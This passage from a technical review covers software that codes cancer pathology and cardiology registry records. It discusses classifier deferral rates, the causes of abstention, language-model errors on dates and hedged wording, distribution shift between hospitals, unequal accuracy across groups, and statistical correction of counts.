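| Site | 70 | 92.0% | 24.5% | 98.8% | 29% |
| Laterality | 7 | 91.3% | 43.9% | 98.5% | 18% |
| Histology | 547 | 77.6% | 38.8% | 90.3% | 42% |
| Grade | 9 | 76.7% | 24.1% | 83.4% | 44% |
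| Subsite | 314 | 65.1% | 20.4% | 73.7% | 69% |

The classifier deferred no reports for behaviour, which was already above the 95% target. For laterality it deferred 43.9%, though an ordinary network would have coded more than four in five of those correctly. Subsite was far harder, yet the classifier deferred less than half as many reports and got more than a quarter of the accepted values wrong. The deferral rates therefore partly reflect how the researchers tuned the classifier for each field. Their 2025 system, which had to reach 97% on every field, deferred more reports for subsite (72.0%) than for laterality (21.5%).

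The network was much better at site, which has 70 codes, than at grade, which has nine, so the number of codes doesn't explain the difficulty either. Dhaubhadel and colleagues suggest that grade, histology and subsite have overlapping and changing definitions, and noisier labels in the training data.

### Different fields, different reports

A registry that needs several fields will defer more reports than it would for the field with the most deferrals alone, unless the same reports are difficult for every field. When both site and histology were needed, 49.4% of reports were deferred. The figure would have been 38.8% if every report deferred for site had also been deferred for histology, and 63.2% if none had. In fact, a little over half of the reports deferred for site were also deferred for histology.

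Deferrals for site and laterality overlapped more. About 72% of the reports deferred for site were also deferred for laterality, probably because only paired organs have a side, so a reader who doesn't know the organ can't be sure of the side.

| Fields that the software must accept together | Reports deferred | Accepted reports with all these fields right |
|---|---|---|
| Site, behaviour | 24.5% | 96.6% |
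| Site, behaviour, histology | 49.4% | 89.5% |
| Site, behaviour, laterality | 50.8% | 95.6% |
| Site, behaviour, histology, laterality | 66.8% | 90.1% |
| The same four and grade | 72.2% | 76.1% |

A registry that needs site, behaviour, histology and laterality would therefore get all four from the software for only a third of reports, and about one in ten of those would contain an error. Multiplying the accuracies of the four fields gives an expected 86% of these reports without errors. The actual figure is 90.1%, so the reports that the software accepts on every field tend to be easy ones.

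Adding grade raises deferrals by only about five percentage points but lowers accuracy by 14, because the classifier accepts many wrong grades.

### Words that lead to abstention

Dhaubhadel and colleagues looked for the causes of abstention with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which hides random sets of words in a report, runs the classifier on each altered copy and estimates how much each word raises or lowers the probability of a given answer. "Abstain" counts as an answer, so LIME can also show which words make abstention more likely. They used 100,000 altered copies per report. For each of three cancers, they compared 320 reports whose site the classifier had identified correctly with 320 on which it had abstained.

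| | Breast | Lung | Prostate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reports that name the organ | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Deferred reports that name the organ | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Correct reports with a word containing "metast" | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| Deferred reports with a word containing "metast" | 53% | 65% | 53% |
| Of the deferred reports where LIME highlighted "metast", share where it pushed towards abstaining | 71% | 31% | 36% |

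Many of the deferred reports never name the organ, so some may lack the information. But many others do name it, so something else in the text must have caused the deferral.

One likely cause of deferral is metastasis. Registries code the place where a cancer began, but a biopsy report may describe a place it has spread to. A report on a liver tumour that came from the breast should get the code for breast, even if most of the text is about the liver. Words containing "metast" were more common in deferred reports for all three cancers, but the evidence from LIME that they caused the abstention is strong only for breast cancer. In lung and prostate reports, these words more often pushed the classifier away from abstaining.

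Another likely cause of deferral is that a report discusses several parts of the body. In about a third of the deferred lung reports in which LIME highlighted the word "lung", that word pushed the classifier towards abstaining. The researchers examined cases in which the organ's own name had this effect and found that the reports mentioned several anatomical sites.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues also name lymph nodes as a cause of deferral, but their figures give this little support. In one breast report that they reproduce, "lymph" and "node" both pushed the model towards abstaining. But in the deferred reports where LIME highlighted "node", the word pushed against abstaining more than 90% of the time. Both words were also more common in correct reports than in deferred ones.

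A registry should not turn these findings into a list of words that trigger deferral. Between 31% and 47% of the correctly coded reports also contained "metast", so such a list would send many easy reports to registrars.

### Labels that belong to the tumour

Some reports cannot be coded correctly by anyone who reads only the report. Registrars assign one set of codes to each tumour after reading everything available, including scan reports and clinic notes. In the training data, every pathology report on that tumour has those codes. An addendum that contains only a biomarker result may therefore be labelled "left breast, ductal carcinoma", although it mentions neither the side nor the histology.

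In *Using case-level context to classify cancer pathology reports*, Gao, Alawad and colleagues (2020) measured how much a tumour's other reports help in classifying each report. They started with 546,806 reports from Louisiana and Kentucky and excluded the fifth that had no other report on the same tumour. Adding a second network that combined information from all the reports on a tumour raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.0% for site, from 75.0% to 81.0% for histology and from 73.1% to 85.7% for grade. The large gain for grade suggests that the grade was often missing from the report being classified but present in another.

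The researchers also read 200 reports for which the original network had chosen the wrong site. In 80 of them, the text either had no information about the labelled site or named two or more sites, usually because the cancer had spread. Adding the other reports corrected 61 of these 80. In the remaining 120, the network had confused neighbouring organs, such as the colon and its junction with the rectum, or the label was a vague code such as "unknown site" although the text named an organ. Adding the other reports corrected only 35 of these. When the researchers coded these reports without seeing the label, they usually gave the same answer as the network.

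The network that made these errors had to answer every time, so the proportions may differ among deferred reports. But the errors suggest that registries should sometimes wait before asking a person. With only the earlier reports on each tumour, accuracy for grade was already 83.6%. If a report lacks the grade and the surgeon has not yet operated, a registrar would find no grade to code, so the software could hold the case until the next report arrives.

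### Four causes of deferred histology codes

Dhaubhadel and colleagues (2025) examined histology, which had the highest deferral rate in the later version of the classifier. LIME was too slow for large numbers of reports, so they used a method that scores every word in a report in one or two seconds. They added up the scores for each word in about 13,000 reports, then grouped reports with similar high-scoring words. The groups pointed to four sources of error: overlapping codes, conflicting evidence, wrong labels and missing information.

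Overlapping codes can make a common cancer harder to classify than a less common one. Adenocarcinoma was the most frequent lung cancer in the data, with 54,821 reports, and the classifier deferred 87.8% of them. It deferred 58.7% of the 17,255 reports of small cell carcinoma. Small cell carcinoma is a distinct category, whereas adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma are both kinds of non-small cell carcinoma, which has its own code for cases that no one has classified further. The classifier deferred 99.2% of reports with that broader label. Its training treats the codes as unrelated, so it penalizes calling an adenocarcinoma "non-small cell" as heavily as calling it something completely different. Dhaubhadel and colleagues propose a smaller penalty for confusing related codes.

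Conflicting evidence means a report contains words for two or more types, such as "adenocarcinoma" and "squamous". Label noise means the reference label is wrong, which shows up when every relevant word in the report supports a different code. The researchers read all 29 lung reports in one group that the classifier had accepted and wrongly coded as squamous cell carcinoma, and their findings supported the split between these two explanations.

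Missing information does not always lead to deferral. The classifier accepted some breast reports that contained none of the words "ductal", "lobular" or "mixed" and coded them as ductal carcinoma. It was right, because most breast cancers in the data are ductal. A high score can therefore mean either that the report states the diagnosis or only that the diagnosis is common. Requiring the software to point to the passage that supports each value would distinguish these cases.

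The researchers did not count how many deferrals each cause explains or test whether their proposed remedies reduce them. They also studied only the most common lung and breast cancers, and the causes may differ for other cancers.

### Questions that language models get wrong

Language models can read a whole chart, which removes some of the limits of coding one report at a time, but a chart may contain several versions of the same fact. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested models on two US heart registries run by the American College of Cardiology. Two trained abstractors answered every question independently, then settled on 4,715 consensus answers.

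In a pilot with three patients, a model searched each record for documents that might answer each question. It found an average of 89 documents per question about medical history and risk factors, but classified fewer than half as usable. In the main test, with 25 patients at another hospital, the abstractors limited the documents for each type of question. They had already sorted the questions into six types by how much clinical reasoning they needed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions and Claude Haiku 3.5 the simpler ones.

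| Type of question | Questions | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the patient received a drug or had an event | 62 | 96.1% | 78.3% |
| Whether the patient has a condition | 41 | 94.9% | 68.0% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% | 48.0% |
| Laboratory values and measurements | 10 | 90.1% | 72.0% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | 12.0% |
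| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% | 20.0% |

The timing result comes from only four questions, and accuracy on them ranged from 20% to 88%. The hardest was when the patient had arrived, a time that could differ between the triage note, the ambulance handover and the nursing intake form. The hardest interpretation question was why the patient went to the catheter laboratory. Answering it requires combining symptoms, heart tracings, blood tests and the clinical story.

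The models had instructions to decline when not confident, but they did so for only 43 of 4,214 answers. They gave roughly nine wrong answers for each refusal. They declined more often on timing questions (4.9%) than on drug and event questions (0.2%), but still far too rarely to catch most of the errors. A hospital could instead send every answer to certain questions, such as arrival time, to an abstractor. It would need to choose these questions individually rather than by category, because some interpretation questions had perfect accuracy.

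Matheson and colleagues argue that the hard questions have right answers, because the two abstractors agreed about 98% of the time before discussing their differences. However, they did not record agreement for each type of question. A 2% disagreement rate across 4,214 answers is about 84 disagreements, so the abstractors could have disagreed about every patient on three of the questions. The overall figure therefore can't show whether people also struggled with the two hardest questions. Two of the researchers work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it.

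Dates were also the hardest fields in cancer records. *Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on eight fields for 5,939 patients with seven types of cancer. The best models had an F1 of about 0.8 on fields with fewer than ten codes and 0.77 on fields with more than 30, so the number of codes hardly mattered. But they gave the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment only about 55% of the time. They came within 30 days of the registry's date about 85% of the time, which may be enough to find candidates for a trial but not to complete a registry entry.

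When the three better models gave an invalid answer, they had most often returned no value, often with the explanation that the records had too little information. If they could not find an exact date, they typically gave the month or year. The two smaller models were more likely to guess. The study counted a blank or partial date as an error, but in a working system these would be some of the easiest cases to defer. If the model had found the month, the reviewer could start from there.

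### Hedged wording

A clearly written diagnosis can still be uncertain. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, tested whether language models keep phrases such as "possible pneumonia" when they rewrite clinical text. They collected 1,200 discharge, radiology and pathology documents and used software to identify 9,184 findings whose wording showed how sure the writer was. Three models then summarized the documents for clinicians and rewrote them for patients.

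With ordinary instructions, the models turned 38% to 45% of the findings they kept into definite statements. Telling them to preserve uncertainty lowered this to 24–29% in summaries and 34–40% in versions for patients. About a third of the original findings were firm negatives such as "no evidence of" a disease, so these figures cover more than hedges. The software that found the phrases was 82% accurate on a sample checked by two of the researchers.

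The study did not test coding, but an extraction system that summarizes a long chart before coding it could lose the doubt in the summary, and a confidence score would then apply only to "pneumonia". Asking a model directly how certain the record is about a finding works better. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash one finding at a time and asked it to choose among five levels of certainty, it was right 78.4% of the time. It was best at recognizing definite absence and worst at recognizing "possible".

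Even a model that understands ordinary English perfectly could break a registry's rules on hedged wording. Du and colleagues put "likely" and "probable" at the same level of certainty, but Harrison and Van Dyke explain in *Ambiguous and Definitive Terms for Determining Histology in the Solid Tumor Rules* that SEER separates them. Under the 2026 rules, "probable", "most likely" and "consistent with" are definitive, so the registrar codes the specific type that follows them. "Likely", "favor" and "suspicious for" are ambiguous, so the registrar needs clinical confirmation or matching treatment before coding the specific type.

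Under this update, registrars can code some cases that previously needed more documents. If a kidney report says "renal cell carcinoma consistent with clear cell renal cell carcinoma", the registrar can now code the clear cell type from that report alone. A lung biopsy report that says "carcinoma, likely small cell carcinoma" still requires confirmation, for example from an oncologist's note. The older rule, which Dhaubhadel and colleagues quote for lung cancer, treated "consistent with" as ambiguous, and a classifier trained on older codes may keep applying it with high confidence.

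Software can apply such lists more reliably by looking up the exact phrase than by judging its meaning. Oregon has a similar list for deciding whether a report counts as a cancer diagnosis, and tells registrars not to substitute "likely" for "most likely". But each list has its own purpose. SEER warns registrars not to use its histology lists to decide whether a case is reportable or how far a cancer has spread.

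### When to change the rule, add a code or defer

A clearer rule is the best remedy when people who have read the whole record could still reasonably choose different values. *Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (2025) describes reports that gave conflicting values in different sections, and a data dictionary that did not specify which section to use. The dictionary also had no instruction for open-ended values such as "<1mm". If these reports were sent to reviewers one by one, each reviewer might make up a different rule, whereas a single decision, such as which section takes priority, would settle them all.

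Changing a rule can create doubt. After SEER removed "consistent with" from the list of terms that make a blood cancer reportable, a registrar asked in SEER's *Question 20260008* (2026) whether the phrase should still be on it. If software starts deferring many reports with the same phrase, the registry should check the rule before it adds reviewers.

A "not stated" code suits a fact that is missing from the record, provided that the software does not treat the omission as a "no". The prompts in Murin's *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* allow "no" only if the note explicitly denies the feature, and a remark about the patient's family does not count. In Vera Zúñiga's *Unknown is not normal* (2026), treating missing findings as normal in 1,200 synthetic emergency cases reduced accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category.

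Models often answer when a record lacks the necessary facts, even if they have the option to say so. In *When Confidence Fails* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, chose "insufficient information" most often, but in only 38.2% of such cases. The wrong answers that models gave instead often had high confidence. A hospital should therefore test its system on records with the relevant fact removed.

Some missing facts can be left unresolved without asking a person. Vera Zúñiga's system calculates the lowest and highest risk scores that the unknown facts would allow, and asks nothing if both lead to the same decision. In a test with a simulated clinician, this halved the number of questions. An extraction system could likewise accept "not stated" for a minor field and defer only when the missing value would change how someone uses the record.

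An "uncertain" code suits doubt expressed in the report itself. If a radiologist writes "possible pneumonia" in an X-ray report, a reviewer who reads the same report cannot tell whether the patient had pneumonia. The software can record "possible" correctly without help if the field allows it. If the field allows only "yes" or "no", a person must look for later evidence or apply a rule.

Deferral is most useful when the answer exists but someone has to reconcile documents or use clinical judgement to find it. Examples include metastasis reports when the original site appears in another document, and conflicting arrival times once the registry has defined which moment counts. Cancer stage often needs both a clear field definition and a reviewer. In *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), clinical experts who used an extraction tool had trouble with all three of their staging tasks.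 A clinician's stage can differ from a pathologist's, and either can change over time, but the tool read each part of the record separately. The field definition can specify which stage to record and at what date. The reviewer then needs the whole series of notes, because the note that triggered the deferral may not contain the answer.

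## New hospitals, rare cancers and skewed statistics

A registry sets its threshold using records it has already checked, then applies it to new records that may differ. A hospital may adopt another report template, a laboratory may update its software, or a clinic that treats unusual cancers may start sending reports. Such a difference between the records a system was built on and those it now processes is called a distribution shift. Conformal guarantees no longer hold when a shift occurs, because they depend on old and new cases being alike.

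### What a fixed threshold does with changed records

If the software gives unfamiliar reports low scores, more of them fall below the threshold and registrars notice a longer queue. If it misreads them but still gives them high scores, the queue doesn't change and the errors enter the database, where they may go unnoticed.

Dhaubhadel and colleagues saw both effects in 2020 when they moved their abstaining classifier from Louisiana and Kentucky to Utah and New Jersey without changing it.

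| Field | Deferred, original states | Deferred, new states | Errors among accepted, original states | Errors among accepted, new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
| Site | 24.5% | 28.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Laterality | 43.9% | 48.2% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Histology | 38.8% | 47.4% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Grade | 24.1% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Subsite | 20.4% | 21.7% | 26.3% | 28.6% |

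The classifier deferred more reports on five of the six fields, so it treated some of the unfamiliar reports as difficult. But errors among accepted reports rose on all six. For behaviour, the error rate rose by more than half while the classifier still deferred nothing, so staff who watched only the queue of deferred reports would have had no warning. The researchers' conclusion that the classifier generalizes well is fair for site and laterality, where more than 97% of accepted values were still right, but less so for grade, where more than one in five was wrong.

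When a model is used somewhere new, its performance falls most on rare cancers. In *Class Imbalance in Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, De Angeli, Gao and colleagues (2022) trained a network on six SEER registries and tested it on a seventh, repeating this with each registry left out in turn. The network had to classify every report. Its histology accuracy was up to 3.5 percentage points lower on the unseen registry than on held-out reports from the registries it was trained on. Its macro F1, which gives a code with ten reports the same weight as one with 100,000, was up to 14 points lower. For subsite, accuracy fell by up to 5.6 points and macro F1 by up to 15.8.

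Common cancers made up similar shares of the reports in both groups, but the mix of rare ones differed widely. The ten most common histology codes covered 62.8% of the two million reports, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on the other 635. One training method that emphasized rare codes raised macro F1 by about ten points in the familiar registries but only about two in the unseen one. A registry therefore can't assume an improvement measured elsewhere will carry over.

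Deferral can stop working when the shift is large enough. In satellite-image tests described in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), deferring the least confident 10% of answers normally raised accuracy. As the shift became more severe, the gain shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models deferral lowered accuracy, because the deferred answers were right more often than those kept. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports a similar trend in tests that included cancer images from an unfamiliar hospital system. Pathology text may be less affected than images, and the registry results above show a much milder effect.

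Language models are also overconfident with text that fits none of the available codes. In one experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, four models had to choose among six classes for symptom descriptions that belonged to none of them. Ideally, a model would spread its probability evenly across the classes, for an entropy of 2.58 bits. Token probabilities gave 1.0 to 2.1 bits, where 1.0 is equivalent to an even split between just two classes. *When Confidence Fails* found that wording a prompt to express uncertainty did not make models less confident or more likely to abstain.

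### Checks for unfamiliar documents

A classifier's confidence score compares the available codes with each other. A separate check can compare the document with the documents the system was trained on. This check can run before the classifier and send unfamiliar documents straight to a person, or it can run alongside the classifier, so that the software accepts a value only when the confidence score is high and the document looks familiar.

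*Selective Information Extraction Strategies for Cancer Pathology Reports with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes such a check for a network that codes tumour sites. The algorithm gives each report a rejection score based on how the network's phrase filters respond to it. It needs no retraining and was effective at excluding reports that lacked the information needed to identify the site.

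*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods for detecting unfamiliar documents by the data they require. A registry that has examples of unfamiliar documents can train a detector on them, though the next unfamiliar document may look nothing like the examples. If it has only its own coded reports, it can measure how far a new report lies from the known groups. If its reports have no codes, it can still flag text that would be improbable in them.

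*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing several detectors on the medical data at hand before choosing one. For instance, a registry could train its system without one hospital's reports and then see which detectors flag those reports.

A gradual change may not show in any single document. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) lists statistical tests that compare a whole batch of new inputs with the old ones, along with possible remedies. One remedy is to train the model further on local examples. Another is to give more weight to the checked reports that most resemble the new ones, but this fails if the new hospital sends a kind of report that the registry has never checked.

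None of these checks measures accuracy. A rare tumour described in the usual template looks familiar but may get the wrong code, and a report in a new template can be easy to code even if it looks strange. When a hospital joins, the registry should therefore also have people check a random sample of the values the software accepts from that hospital's records.

### A filter moved from Seattle to Kentucky

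Hands, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification*, show how moving a model to a new setting can affect a working registry. The Kentucky Cancer Registry receives many pathology reports unrelated to cancer, so it filters incoming reports with OncoID, a neural network that decides whether a report contains a finding the registry must record. Reports classified as "reportable" go to a person, and those classified as "non-reportable" are removed from view. A false flag therefore adds some reading time, but a miss can lose a cancer case unless another document reveals it.

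The first version of OncoID was trained on Seattle reports and was 98.6% accurate there, but in Kentucky it flagged far too many irrelevant reports. The researchers trained a new version on 1.38 million Kentucky reports and compared the two versions on another 418,166. The Seattle version missed 1.0% of reportable reports and wrongly flagged 18.3% of the rest. The Kentucky version missed 0.3% and wrongly flagged 9.7%, so staff would read about 23,000 fewer irrelevant reports in a set of that size.

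The Kentucky figures depend on the relative penalties for the two kinds of error during training. Counts below preceded by "about" are estimates from the published rates.

| Weighting in training | Reportable reports missed | Other reports wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% (about 3,700) | 2.1% (about 5,500) |
| 15 to 1 | 0.3% (478) | 9.7% (25,448) |
| 30 to 1 | 0.2% (about 300) | 12.8% (about 33,700) |

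The researchers wanted the fewest misses with false flags below 10%, so they chose a weighting of 15 to 1. Compared with no weighting, this adds about six reviews for each miss it prevents. Raising the weighting to 30 to 1 would add roughly 50 reviews for each further miss prevented. The unweighted model had the best F1, so a registry that chose by that score would have missed about eight times as many reportable reports.

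The misses were concentrated in rare cancers. Among reports that the registry had linked to a known case, the model missed 0.01% for breast cancer and 0.05% for lung cancer. Its miss rates were highest for cancers of the tongue, mouth and gum. The researchers read 30 randomly chosen misses and found nothing reportable in 26, so those labels were probably wrong. The other four were real misses, all involving rare conditions.

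#### The audit of 600 reports

To measure the errors in the labels, the researchers sampled 300 reports labelled reportable and 300 labelled non-reportable. Two specialists who had not assigned the original labels read each report independently, and a third settled disagreements. They relabelled 62 reportable reports as non-reportable and one non-reportable report as reportable, which lowered the estimated share of reportable reports from 50.0% to 39.8%.

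The 50.0% came from how the researchers built the sample, so neither figure describes the registry's incoming reports. In the whole test set, 37% of reports were labeled reportable. If the audit's error rates apply there, the true share is about 30%.

The wrong labels arose mostly because a single specialist had sorted the reports quickly and deliberately kept anything that might matter. The Kentucky version learned to do the same and flagged 61 of the 62 reports that the auditors later judged non-reportable. If these count as false flags, its false-flag rate in the full test set rises from 9.7% to about 19%, and the Seattle version's rises from 18.3% to about 27%. The Kentucky version is still clearly better, but reviewers would spend more time on irrelevant reports than the 9.7% figure implies.

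The miss rates are less certain than the false-flag rates. About half the test set consists of reports that the Seattle version had already discarded in routine use. Nobody had read them, and the researchers counted them all as non-reportable, so a cancer among them could not count as a miss for either version. The audit included 243 of these reports, and none was reportable, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.2%. At that rate, about 2,500 of the discarded reports would be reportable, several times the 478 misses that the researchers counted.

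A shift also appeared in the discarded reports, with no new hospital involved. When the researchers reran the unchanged Seattle version on these reports, it flagged 1.8% as reportable. Since the first run, software updates and changes by the laboratories had altered how the text came out of the electronic messages.

Another registry's filter provides a rough comparison with Kentucky's. *Classifying Tumor Reportability Status From Unstructured Electronic Pathology Reports Using Language Models* reports that the filter was 98% accurate on reportable tumours and 91% on non-reportable ones, with similar results across ethnic groups and sexes. The filter's false-flag rate is close to Kentucky's, but it misses about 2% of reportable tumours. The test reports had all passed a rule-based filter first, so they may have been harder to classify.

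### One threshold, unequal results

Even with no shift, a threshold can meet its target overall but miss it for a particular group. The breast cancer results of Dhaubhadel and colleagues from 2025 are an extreme case. Their classifier had to be 97% accurate on accepted histology codes, and it was about 98% accurate on breast reports.

| Reference label | Deferred | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong |
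|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal carcinoma | 60.2% | 39.8% | About 0% |
| Lobular carcinoma | 85.7% | 13.7% | 0.6% |
| Mixed ductal and lobular | 94.1% | 0% | 5.9% |
| Intraductal mixed with other types | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% |
| All other types | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

For the last three groups, almost every accepted value was wrong. These groups make up a fifth of the breast reports but fewer than 2% of the accepted ones, so their errors barely affect the average. Some of the errors may reflect labels that registrars took from other documents. Still, a search for mixed carcinomas will find none, even though a code of ductal is right about 98% of the time.

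*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied the same problem in five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Deferral raised average accuracy in all five but helped the worst-performing group less than the others. In a task on pairs of sentences, deferring half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. In a task on hair colour in photographs, deferring more cases lowered the worst group's accuracy.

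Deferring unsure cases can lower a model's accuracy on the remaining cases in one group of patients if the model relies on a clue that misleads it for that group. Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. Suppose 100 patients have fluid but no tube (the figures are invented). The model is unsure about 40 of them and gets 20 right, and it is confident about the other 60 but also gets only 20 right. If it answers every case, it is right on 40%. If it defers the 40 unsure cases, it is right on 33% of the cases it answers.

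The effect does not always occur. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that deferring uncertain cases lowered error rates but had no reliable effect on two measures of fairness between groups, much like deferring at random. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that the danger is greatest when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. A registry therefore has to measure the effect on its own groups.

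Checking a model for demographic bias is difficult when some groups are small. Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, studied a site classifier trained on 3.5 million SEER reports, 84.2% of them from White patients. They conclude that it works without significant demographic bias, because the features that best predict site contribute little to predicting race. But they also report that recall for each site differed between racial groups by an average of about 52 percentage points. Much of that gap could be chance, because the test set had only about 2,800 reports from Native American patients for 70 sites, or 40 per site on average, and far fewer for rare sites. The gap doesn't prove bias, but the figures are too imprecise to rule it out. The study did not test deferral.

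### Separate thresholds for each group

The obvious remedy is to give each group its own threshold. In the drug label study by Shrestha and Kim, separate thresholds exposed a problem in the section on use in children that a single threshold had missed. This approach works best for groups the registry can identify before coding, such as hospitals or age groups.

A cancer's true histology is not known in advance, so it cannot determine which threshold to apply, and a threshold for each assigned code is a poor substitute. The classifier never assigns the code "mixed ductal and lobular", so a threshold for that code would have no effect. It codes the mixed cancers it accepts as ductal. A stricter threshold for "ductal" would catch some of them, but only by deferring many correct ductal codes.

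Small groups may also have too few checked cases to support their own threshold. If confident answers are wrong more often than less confident ones, as in the chest tube example, no threshold will help, and the registry must defer every case in the group to a person or improve the model. Jones and colleagues found that deferral helped every group when they trained the model to be about equally accurate in each, but this requires knowing the groups during training.

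A registry can set the share of cases it defers in each group, using a method from *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021). The method assumes that people will handle the deferred cases accurately and fairly. If reviews are slow, a group with more deferrals will wait longer.

Separate error limits also protect against a change in the mix of cases. Suppose software accepts the same share of benign and cancer reports, and gets 1% of the accepted benign ones and 5% of the accepted cancers wrong. At a hospital where 10% of reports describe cancer, 1.4% of accepted values are wrong. At a cancer centre where 60% do, 3.4% are wrong, which breaks an overall limit of 3% even though the error rate for each kind of report is unchanged. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that limits set separately for two classes remain valid when the proportions change.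 This holds only if the reports within each class stay the same, so a new template could still break the limits.

### How deferred cases distort statistics

Deferral can distort statistics even if every accepted value is right. The deferred cases are not a random selection, so an analyst who uses only accepted values leaves out the patients whose reports were hard to read.

Suppose a registry receives reports on 10,000 breast cancers in a year, of which 9,500 are ductal and 500 are mixed ductal and lobular. The software defers 60% of the ductal reports and 94% of the mixed ones, close to the real rates above. It codes the other 30 mixed cancers as ductal. Registrars code every deferred report correctly.

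| | True count | Deferred cases dropped | Year end, reviews six months late | All deferred cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ductal | 9,500 | 3,830 | 6,680 | 9,530 |
| Mixed | 500 | 0 | 235 | 470 |
| Mixed as a share of the total | 5.0% | 0% | 3.4% | 4.7% |

If the analyst drops the deferred cases, the mixed type disappears from the statistics. If registrars review them six months late, half are still awaiting review when the year ends. The count of mixed cancers is then half what it will eventually be, and their share of the total is also too low. Comparing this year with a completed earlier year would show a sharp fall that did not happen. The same delay could make a new hospital with an unfamiliar template appear to have fewer cases than its neighbours.

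*Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) found a comparable distortion in real pneumonia data. A simple automated selection of patients came close to the manual reference, but errors on a minority of cases substantially shifted the death rate. Narrowing the selection improved the result, but the researchers warn that a much narrower group may have its own hard-to-estimate biases. A group made up only of accepted cases has the same weakness.

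### Repairing the counts

Reviewing every deferred case takes 6,170 reviews and recovers 470 of the 500 mixed cancers in the example. The system misclassified the other 30 with high confidence, so it never deferred them to a registrar.

A random sample takes far fewer reviews. If registrars review one deferred report in ten, they will find about 47 mixed cancers in 617 reports, and multiplying by ten gives 470. To estimate the confident errors, they must also check one accepted report in ten, which adds 383 reviews and about three more mixed cancers. The total estimate is then 500, with a margin of error of about 130. The sample must be random because if registrars picked the quickest reports first, multiplying by ten would magnify the bias.

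The software's answers add little to this estimate because it never outputs the mixed code. They help more with codes that it usually gets right. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out a method called prediction-powered inference, which corrects the software's figure with a random sample that people have checked. In its simplest form:

corrected share = software's share in unchecked reports + (people's share − software's share in checked reports)

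Suppose the software answers every time and codes 7% of 10,000 reports as lobular carcinoma. Registrars check 1,000 of the reports at random. The software coded 70 of these as lobular, but 10 of the 70 were something else and it missed 20 others, so the true number is 80, or 8%. The software's share in the sample is one percentage point too low, and adding that point to its 7% for all the reports gives a corrected share of 8%. This estimate is unbiased however biased the software is, because the random sample measures the software's bias.

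The margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 if the registry used only the registrars' 1,000 codes. Without the software, the registry would need about 2,000 checked reports to get the margin down to 1.2 points. The full formula also has a setting for how much weight to give the software's answers, so that poor answers need not make the estimate less precise.

Registrars can save more work by checking low-confidence reports more often than high-confidence ones. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) shows how to do this without bias if the analyst knows each report's chance of being selected. If registrars check half the low-confidence reports and one in 50 of the high-confidence ones, each correction counts twice in the first group and 50 times in the second. In the best cases in the paper's experiments, the method needed over 80% fewer checks than a standard sample.

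That saving depends on the confidence scores. If many errors have high scores, the estimate will swing widely depending on how many of them happen to be sampled, because each one counts 50 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) addresses this problem with a sampling method designed for unreliable scores. After a distribution shift, when scores are least trustworthy, a registry would do better to sample more evenly. Every accepted report still needs some chance of selection, or errors with high scores will never appear in the sample.

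Researchers who receive only the finished data can sometimes correct for known error rates. If software finds 99% of patients with a disease but wrongly marks 10% of patients without it, a disease that affects 5% of people will appear to affect over 14%. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* explains how to use error rates from a validation sample to recover the true figure and to adjust comparisons between treatments. Without such a sample, an outside survey may serve as the reference. *Using Calibration to Reduce Measurement Error in Prevalence Estimates* (Chan, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) used a survey to calibrate New York City's estimates of conditions such as diabetes and depression.

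These error rates have to come from the population under study. The filter's accuracy in Seattle would have been useless for correcting Kentucky's counts.

Statistical correction also fixes only the totals. In the breast cancer example, registrars can estimate from a sample that there were about 500 mixed carcinomas, but they can't tell which patients had the roughly 450 that no registrar has seen. The estimate is enough to calculate an incidence rate. To invite those patients to a trial, someone would have to review all the deferred reports, and would still miss the 30 patients whose cancers the software confidently coded as ductal.

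## What the human reviewer adds

A deferral prevents an error only if the reviewer enters the right value. The reviewer opens the record, often with the software's suggestion beside it, then confirms the value, corrects it, records that the fact is missing, or looks for another document. People make mistakes at each of these steps, so a registry needs to know how accurate its software and reviewers are together.

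### Accuracy of the whole process

Every final value comes either from the software or from a reviewer, so:

accuracy of the whole process = coverage × selective accuracy + deferral rate × reviewer accuracy on deferred cases

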